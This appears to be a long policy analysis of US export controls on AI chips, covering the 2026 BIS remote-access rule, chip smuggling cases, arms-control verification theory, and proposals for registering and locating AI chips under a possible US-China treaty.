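Renting chips abroad was a separate problem, because the chips never enter China. A customer in Beijing can send a job over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and get the results back. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the new rule on remote access as a significant exception to it.

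The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since a presidential order in September.) The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

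The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre where restricted companies have, or will have, access to an "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) above 12 million (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

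TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. An H100 performs at most about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

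Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. Since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, a data centre would exceed the limit by giving restricted companies the use of 758 H100s. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

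TPP measures only calculation, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models.

The limit is less than half of what the worldwide rule would have let most buyers import each year without a licence, which was 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. At the limit, 757 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10,000 would take 29 days. Restricted companies can therefore still rent enough chips from one data centre to run models or train smaller ones, but not enough to train a very large model quickly.

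Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that work as a single pool. The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries who rent chips to train models for a Chinese company. An operator may exceed the limit if restricted companies use the capacity only to recommend products or content and the exporter reports the arrangement.

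BIS relies heavily on sellers to enforce the limit. A chip exporter must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, which removes much of the advantage of not asking. A data centre that later starts renting too much capacity to restricted companies needs a licence for the chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

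Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are especially likely to send them on to forbidden users. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved buyers.

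The new limit does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the limit has no enforcement record yet.

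### The smuggling cases

The clearest evidence of evasion comes from criminal cases. GZERO Media reports that the US Justice Department has brought roughly six over AI chips. The largest publicly reported cases, including one in Taiwan, are at different stages:

| Case | Made public | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global | December 2025 | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas |
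| Two businessmen in the same investigation | December 2025 | Not stated separately | Charges |
| Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | March 2026 | $510 million or $2.5 billion | Charges |
| Several people in Taiwan, over 74 servers | August 2026 | About $40 million | Charges |
| One man in the United States | 2026 | $300 million | Charges |

Only the first case has produced convictions. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that Hsu and his company admitted smuggling H100 and H200 chips. The wider network allegedly used false buyers, labels and export papers. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Trump's announcement did not make the earlier shipments legal, because the smugglers had no licence.

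Reports differ on the size of the Super Micro case, perhaps because they measure different things. Reuters puts the value of the diverted technology at about $2.5 billion. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives $2.5 billion as the total sales to a Bangkok company that was allegedly a front. GZERO Media gives $510 million for servers allegedly sent to China.

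US officials argue that Nvidia should have been suspicious of the Bangkok company. The servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space, which the company did not have, and the total capacity of all the AI data centres operating in Thailand was only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag". Comparing the order with the available electricity would at least have given someone a reason to visit, even though new companies sometimes order equipment before they have somewhere to put it.

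Visits have not been reliable either. GZERO Media reports that local sales staff at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to keep selling, often make the visits, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly misled inspectors about which servers they were looking at. Visits in the 1990s could at least confirm where a computer was, but inspectors have struggled to do this for AI servers.

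Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. Unnamed US officials believe smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Engadget. Bloomberg had earlier reported on plans for dozens of data centres in western China that could house that many. The officials have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot check the number.

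The criminal cases allow a rough check on the officials' estimate of 115,000 chips. The servers in the Taiwanese case were worth about $540,000 each. If each held eight chips and prices were similar in the other cases, all the cases in the table together would involve 15,000 to 44,000 chips, depending on which value for the Super Micro case is correct. That is between an eighth and two-fifths of the officials' estimate, so either prosecutors have reached only a minority of the trade or the estimate is too high.

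US law has little force once the chips are in China, where sellers can trade them openly. GZERO Media notes that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips as recently as November 2026.

### Megaspeed and the rented data centres

Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect, as the investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows. According to the official timeline, as summarised by the technology news site MeriTalk, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. The US government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist only in late November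 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

Investigators are trying to establish whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. GZERO Media mentions an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up with a technology company in Shanghai. No charges have been reported. Megaspeed said it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

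Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations, but its prime minister has said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes him as also saying that the chips never entered Singapore. American investigators therefore need help from a government whose laws Megaspeed may not have broken, in a case about chips that went to other countries.

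Megaspeed's dealings with Chinese customers would not by themselves prove smuggling. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence until November 2026, and most lawyers and companies understood the rules to allow renting those chips to Chinese customers. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Not all of that capacity uses restricted chips, but Maria Cantwell, a US senator, has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

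BIS now argues that some of these rental arrangements were already illegal. It says the 2023 rule covered chips for a data centre if a restricted company used more than half of the computing power, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. This claim is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice about cloud services, and courts have yet to test it. Until they do, the rentals are better counted as a gap in the rules than as evasion.

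Closing the gap will require help from the countries that host the data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The Commerce Department has also threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure can work while the United States controls the supply of the best chips, as it did when Washington cut off Huawei's orders at TSMC.

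### The chips that Washington approved

The largest known flow of advanced American chips to China is legal. Licensing records released by a US House committee show that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The Korea Times reports about 880,000, including H200s and MI325Xs.

The approved total is more than seven times the officials' estimate of 115,000 smuggled chips. The comparison is rough because the estimate is a minimum, some smuggled chips are more powerful than any China can buy legally, and the approved total may include weak models. Some approved sales may also never happen, since a licence does not require a sale and the Chinese government has not always welcomed American chips. Even so, if all 115,000 smuggled chips had been B300s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 390,000 H200s,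 fewer than half the chips approved.

The approvals were a policy choice and do not measure how well BIS catches smugglers, but they do affect whether the controls achieve their purpose. Refusing the licences would have kept more computing power from China than stopping every smuggler in the table. US lawmakers have also objected that the Pentagon has linked some of the approved buyers to the Chinese military.

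Legal sales of AI chips to China may lower the price that smugglers can charge for similar chips and so make smuggling less attractive. But they also make the controls harder to enforce, because a restricted chip in a Chinese data centre is less suspicious when it could have arrived under a licence, and investigators must find out whether it did.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese buyers' efforts to get around them. Companies have rented chips abroad, and smugglers have admitted shipping at least $160 million worth. Buyers would be unlikely to accept the extra cost and legal risk if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. This is fairly strong evidence that the controls caused a shortage, but weaker evidence that Chinese AI fell behind as a result, because the rented and smuggled chips partly made up for the shortage.

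Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls help China in the long run because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to improve, while sales by American companies would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Nvidia has also said that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle its products. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang values the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. The guilty pleas also show that some buyers still wanted Nvidia chips enough to use smugglers. But Huang could still be right about the long run, because a protected market can help an industry grow even while its products are worse.

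The controls on chipmaking equipment complicate his argument. A Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia needs advanced factories, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of the machines used in them. Extra demand may give Chinese chipmakers more money but not the machines to make the best chips. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for them to have their designs manufactured abroad. China was already trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so not all of its progress since then is a reaction to the controls.

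In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with investment in American research. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that the controls have failed or the claim that they have stopped China. But nobody has a good measure of the delay. To measure it, a researcher would need to know how much computing Chinese companies would have had without the controls, and how much they got through smuggling, rentals and licences.

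Frequent policy changes make this even harder to measure. If Chinese models improve quickly, critics can say that the controls don't work, and supporters can reply that the United States never applied them consistently. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares a future of deal-making with China and one of strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path would leave this dispute just as hard to settle.

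### From one-sided controls to a treaty

Gaps in the enforcement of these controls would make a treaty on AI chips harder to verify. Inspectors would need a list of existing chips to check against, much as New START relied on a shared database of missiles. American sales records could supply part of that list, but they don't show where chips go after a resale, and they wouldn't include chips that Chinese companies make themselves. Smuggled chips would be the easiest for a government to leave off its declaration. If China declared every chip except 11,500 smuggled H100s, a tenth of the officials' estimate, the undeclared chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 days.

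The smuggling record is a poor guide to how often the parties to a treaty would cheat. China has never agreed to the American controls and gets nothing in return for respecting them, so it has no reason to stop its companies from buying smuggled chips. Under a treaty, China would promise to police the same trade in exchange for limits on American AI. It could prosecute dealers whom American courts cannot reach and give inspectors access to data centres. But if the Chinese government decided to cheat, it could protect a secret site far better than any smuggler could.

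A treaty would also have to bind the United States, which the export controls do not. Since 2022 the US government has written a worldwide rule and abandoned it before anyone had to comply, and has gone from a presumption of refusing H200 sales to approving hundreds of thousands of chips. A government can change its own export policy without breaking a promise to anyone. China would want to know what would stop the United States from treating a treaty the same way, and would need to inspect American data centres to check that it was complying.

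## Which technologies can be policed, and is AI hardware one of them?

If the United States and China signed a treaty on AI chips, each would have to let inspectors into its data centres, where they could learn far more than whether it was complying. Two theories, both co-authored by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, explain why states have accepted that risk for some weapons technologies and refused it for others.

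### The danger of proving compliance

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argue as follows:

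1. A deal lasts only if each side is likely enough to detect cheating by the other.
2. Spies and satellites sometimes provide that assurance. If they do not, the states have to admit inspectors.
3. Inspectors also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race, such as the weak points of a military base.
4. The more they see, the more tempted their government is to exploit the information instead of keeping the deal.

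A deal with inspections therefore requires a level of access high enough to expose cheating but low enough to be safe. If no such level exists, the two states will keep arming even though both would gain by stopping.

Coe and Vaynman express the first premise as an inequality. Leaving out a discount for delay, a state complies if

(s + (1 − s) × d) × R ≥ s × G − k.

Here s is the chance that a secret weapons effort quickly succeeds, and d is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if it reveals a new weapon or the other side catches it. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose R is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5. If s is 20%, monitoring has to expose at least 38% of unfinished efforts to deter the state. If s rises to 30% and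 nothing else changes, it has to expose at least 76%. Inspectors therefore need much better access when a violator can finish quickly, as it could with an AI cluster big enough to complete a training run in days.

The monitoring a limit needs also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains little from hiding a few more, so Coe and Vaynman expect such a limit to need less monitoring than a complete ban. By the same reasoning, a generous cap on AI computing should need less monitoring than a prohibition.

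The evidence comes from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, but that office also protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it feared for the regime's survival.

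Between the wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, since nobody could secretly build something so large. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped believing British promises to defend it.

Governments can also misjudge or exaggerate the security risk of inspections. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. That change of mind, which required no new technology, helped make the INF Treaty possible. A government that claims inspections would endanger its security may be right, or it may not want the limits.

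### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies make inspections dangerous. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, they note, so dual use alone cannot explain why some treaties fail, and they argue that two other properties matter more.

"Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how companies make it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly a state can convert the civilian version to military use. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, close access exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

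Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| Military and civilian uses | Extent of use | Cases | Examples | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Best chance of agreement |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, artillery | Agreement with few or restricted inspections |
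| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, recent drones | A "dead zone" with almost no chance |

The history of missile limits fits both theories. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked for inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in isolated underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch sites, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections.

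Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets and their locations. The disagreement matters for AI because better sensors may help find more data centres but cannot make a military one look different from a commercial one.

Enrichment plants are harder to monitor because inspectors have to go inside to check what they are making. States have accepted these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about their other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but raised no concern about wider military secrets. A ban on turning nuclear material into weapons would be much harder to verify, since the work could be done at any military base. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors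 and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. The later attacks on Iran's nuclear sites show that keeping nuclear plants separate from other military activity protects a state's other secrets better than it protects the plants.

Fermenters, the tanks in which manufacturers grow microbes, combine both problems. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, notes that the same tank may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. Both theories therefore correctly predict that the Biological Weapons Convention would have no inspectors. But Vaynman and Volpe's theory also implies that a treaty on biotechnology should have been almost impossible, and most of the world has joined one. They count this treaty as support because its verification is so weak. The theory is hard to refute if a missing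 treaty and a weak one both count as confirmation. Daley adds that the talks on inspections failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls.

Chemical weapons are the most useful comparison for AI. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is possible because only specialised military units used chemical weapons, so a factory visit reveals little about the rest of an army. They assume that governments protect military secrets more carefully than commercial ones. If they are right, inspections of AI chips and data centres will become harder to negotiate as armed forces come to depend on them.

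### How AI chips compare

Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because inspectors could tell a military AI system from a civilian one only by studying its inner workings, which would expose secrets about everything else that used similar software. But this argument is about AI systems, and their study leaves microprocessors out of its 24 technologies because they are components of weapons. A limit on the size of computing clusters or training runs would apply whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish military from civilian work.

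Such a limit would also restrict civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have made it much harder to build mechanised armies in secret by banning all motor vehicles. The economic cost would have been enormous. Limiting only the largest training runs would cost far less, but it would still restrict companies with no military purpose.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US think tank, considers it a mistake to count and cap AI as if it were a weapon. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, with states competing over inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason not to try to count AI systems, but a weaker objection to counting chips, which are one of those inputs.

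The table compares AI chips with the three materials that earlier treaties and export laws have tried to control:

| | Uranium | Precursor chemicals | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Four main commercial enrichers | Thousands of plants | Nature and many laboratories | Several designers, most dependent on one manufacturer |
| Visibility | Radioactive, and processing leaves particles | Plants look ordinary, but samples identify the chemical | Microscopic, and a small laboratory is enough | Single chips are easy to hide, large clusters need power and cooling |
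| Ease of copying | Impossible to copy | Chemists can make more from common ingredients | Reproduce themselves | Very hard, but trained models are easy to copy |
| Civilian value | High, mainly for electricity | Very high across industry | High in medicine and research | Very high across the economy |
| Time from breach to harm | Days or weeks to make bomb parts if highly enriched, months if not | Days or weeks if a plant is ready | Weeks if a strain and equipment are ready | Days to months to train a model, then unknown |

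The times for uranium follow the IAEA's assumptions, and those for chips are calculated from the cluster sizes in the first section. The times for chemicals and pathogens are rough judgements. Chips are like uranium in that few companies can produce them, but their civilian value is more like that of chemicals. The models trained on them can be copied almost as freely as germs multiply.

### Who makes the chips

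Four stages of production limit the supply of the best AI chips, and a handful of companies dominate each one:

| Stage | What happens | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML |
| Advanced fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Advanced packaging | Factories join processors and memory into one unit | TSMC, with smaller capacity at Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor |
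| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory chips feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and delivers a few dozen a year. TSMC makes the leading chips of both Nvidia and AMD. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most advanced chips as they enter the market, which is far more practical than finding them after thousands of buyers have installed them.

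Counting chips at the factory would miss the millions that companies have already sold. The count would also have to include China, where the chipmaker SMIC produces Huawei's AI processors with older lithography machines. Using older machines is slower and wastes more chips, but a treaty that ignored this production would leave China with an uncounted supply. The concentration is also not permanent, because China is investing heavily in the expensive research and years of experience needed to make advanced machines.

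### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Inspectors can tell how close uranium is to being usable in a bomb by measuring its enrichment, because weapons need far higher enrichment than power reactors do. Chips have no similar property that inspectors could measure. The same H100 chip can be used to forecast the weather and then to help design a weapon, and neither job leaves a physical trace on it.

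The other difference is that chips do not end up inside the model they train, as uranium does in a bomb. Training produces a file. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors in Iraq could remove the weapon-usable uranium and leave the country without the means to build a bomb. But inspectors who seized an illegal cluster the day after a training run ended might find that the developer had already sent copies of the model abroad. The developer would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than for training, and could rent them. Monitoring therefore has to catch an illegal training run before it finishes, or at least before the developer copies the result.

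Researchers disagree about how much of the nuclear verification system could still be useful for AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. An itemised list of the hardware in each data centre would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's inventories. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. She thinks a public database of news, patents and shipping records on AI would be much easier to set up, since it needs nobody's permission.

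Baker is more hopeful about the longer term. He argues that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, for instance, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. Baker wrote in 2023, before the attacks on Iran gave governments a new reason to keep such locations secret. Inspectors can also count chips exactly, whereas measurements of plutonium at a plant that handles it in liquid form always have a margin of error.

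### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley uses a deliberately demanding example to show how the problem of dangerous access applies to AI. The United States and China agree that before either carries out a training run above a certain amount of compute, it must declare the run and accept monitoring. To check this, a monitor might want to know how many chips each site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what is moving across the network. The same information could show which sites do military work, how quickly each country could mobilise its computing power, and how a leading AI company organises its research.

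Daley therefore proposes a design rule he calls "filterability", which requires that evidence of compliance be separable from everything else by technical means as well as by the monitoring body's rules. The inspected state must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they should not have seen.

For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a simple sensor for a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI might report only whether a training run had stayed below the limit.

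AI is harder to monitor because even minimal reports reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose a device reported once a day whether a cluster was training a large model. After a year, the other side would know how often the company trained models, how long each run lasted and perhaps when equipment failed. Analysts could combine these dates with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model was due. Governments must also consider what a future AI system could infer from data that monitors store today.

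Daley's main claim is that better analysis can make states less willing to be monitored, because it helps inspectors catch cheating but also lets them extract more secrets from the same data. Deleting the data quickly would reduce this danger but leave less evidence to settle a later dispute. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a neutral third party that reveals only whether a state has complied, though the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust one. Daley considers it unproven that anyone could build a filter that works against a determined state, but he does not claim that the problem is insoluble.

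Even with a good filter, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley calls both numbers political judgements, because no scientist had calculated either.

### Autonomous weapons

Some military uses of AI would escape even perfect monitoring of data centres. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers into it can run its software on a small onboard processor.

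Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a computer board for robots and cameras, went on sale at $249 and performs about 33 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By the formula in US export rules, its total processing performance (TPP) is 33 × 8 = 264, about one-sixtieth of an H100's. Ten thousand drones with one board each would have about as much computing power as 170 H100s. No plausible limit on data centres would cover so little hardware, and an inspector who found the boards in a warehouse could not tell whether they were for drones or for factory robots.

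Inspecting the drones would not help much either. One model might need a soldier's permission before it strikes while another does not, and the only difference could be a software setting that operators can change in minutes. Vaynman and Volpe place drones from 2006 onward in their dead zone. For technologies like these, they suggest rules on behaviour, which other states can check by observing what a weapon does. But nobody can respond until the damage is done, and with an autonomous drone, the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target.

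In a report on AI and arms control, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, similarly considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but sees some potential for rules on particular uses (CNAS 2022). It cites the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has worked very well so far.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva considered a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention requires consensus, so a single objection was enough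 to stop the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for more. Campaigners complained of another two-year delay and said that drones able to strike targets on their own were already in use in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

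Vaynman and Volpe's theory correctly predicts that the talks on autonomous weapons would produce no treaty, but the talks are weak evidence for their explanation. Governments were still arguing over whether to negotiate a binding rule and had not got as far as how to inspect for breaches. Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop these weapons, and they would have had the same reason to object if autonomous drones had been as easy to count as missile silos.

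## How would monitoring of AI computing work?

Monitoring data centres cannot stop an army from putting a small processor in a drone. It might show whether someone is training a very large model, because that takes thousands of AI chips running for weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks:

- tracking new chips, so that all of them go to registered sites
- checking that nobody uses registered chips for forbidden work
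- finding chips that their owners have not declared

If inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but two have no method of finding undeclared sites. Undeclared sites get much harder to find as they shrink. Tracking and checking known chips stays workable for longer, because inspectors deal with each chip individually.

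### From the factory to the register

A register would begin at the few factories that make and package advanced AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors count the finished chips and record an identifier for each one. The maker would then report every sale. Many chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the company that will use them, so each of these would have to confirm which chips it received and where it sent them. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would block sales to buyers outside the agreement by default.

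Chipmakers have sometimes tracked their products by having employees watch a production run and then travel with the sealed crates to the customer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The trade publication calls this expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

When chips arrived at a registered data centre, inspectors would compare them with the register. They could also seal the server racks, much as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. At each later visit they would do a sum like the one for plutonium:

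chips expected = last count + arrivals − departures − chips confirmed destroyed.

Inspectors would notice even one missing chip, unless a data centre had reported it as broken. If a country had 2 million chips and its data centres falsely reported 1% of them as broken each year, they could divert 20,000 chips a year to secret use. Inspectors would therefore need to see the remains of every chip reported as broken.

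Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres. A state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000 and might then train one model across several clusters (distributed training). Tracking chips from the factory would make it harder for the state to get them.

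No international register of this kind exists, and a new one would have to include the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Governments would have to declare their share when they joined, and the other parties would have to judge whether the declarations were complete.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

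Between inspections, a register depends on what owners report. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to check where a chip is: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. Their criteria were accuracy, security, repeatability and whether regulators can verify the results. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers.

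A ping is a short message that a server sends to a chip, which replies automatically. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a trusted server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 km away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so they cannot make the chip seem nearer than it is. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The trusted servers therefore have to be close to the sites where the chips are supposed to be.

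Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, so that no other computer can answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the pings while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

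A disconnected chip does not answer pings. This would not prove that anyone had smuggled it, but inspectors would know which chip to look for. That could save a lot of work for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

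Sources disagree about whether location checks are practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. It adds that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that ping checks could run on software alone and would be relatively cheap.

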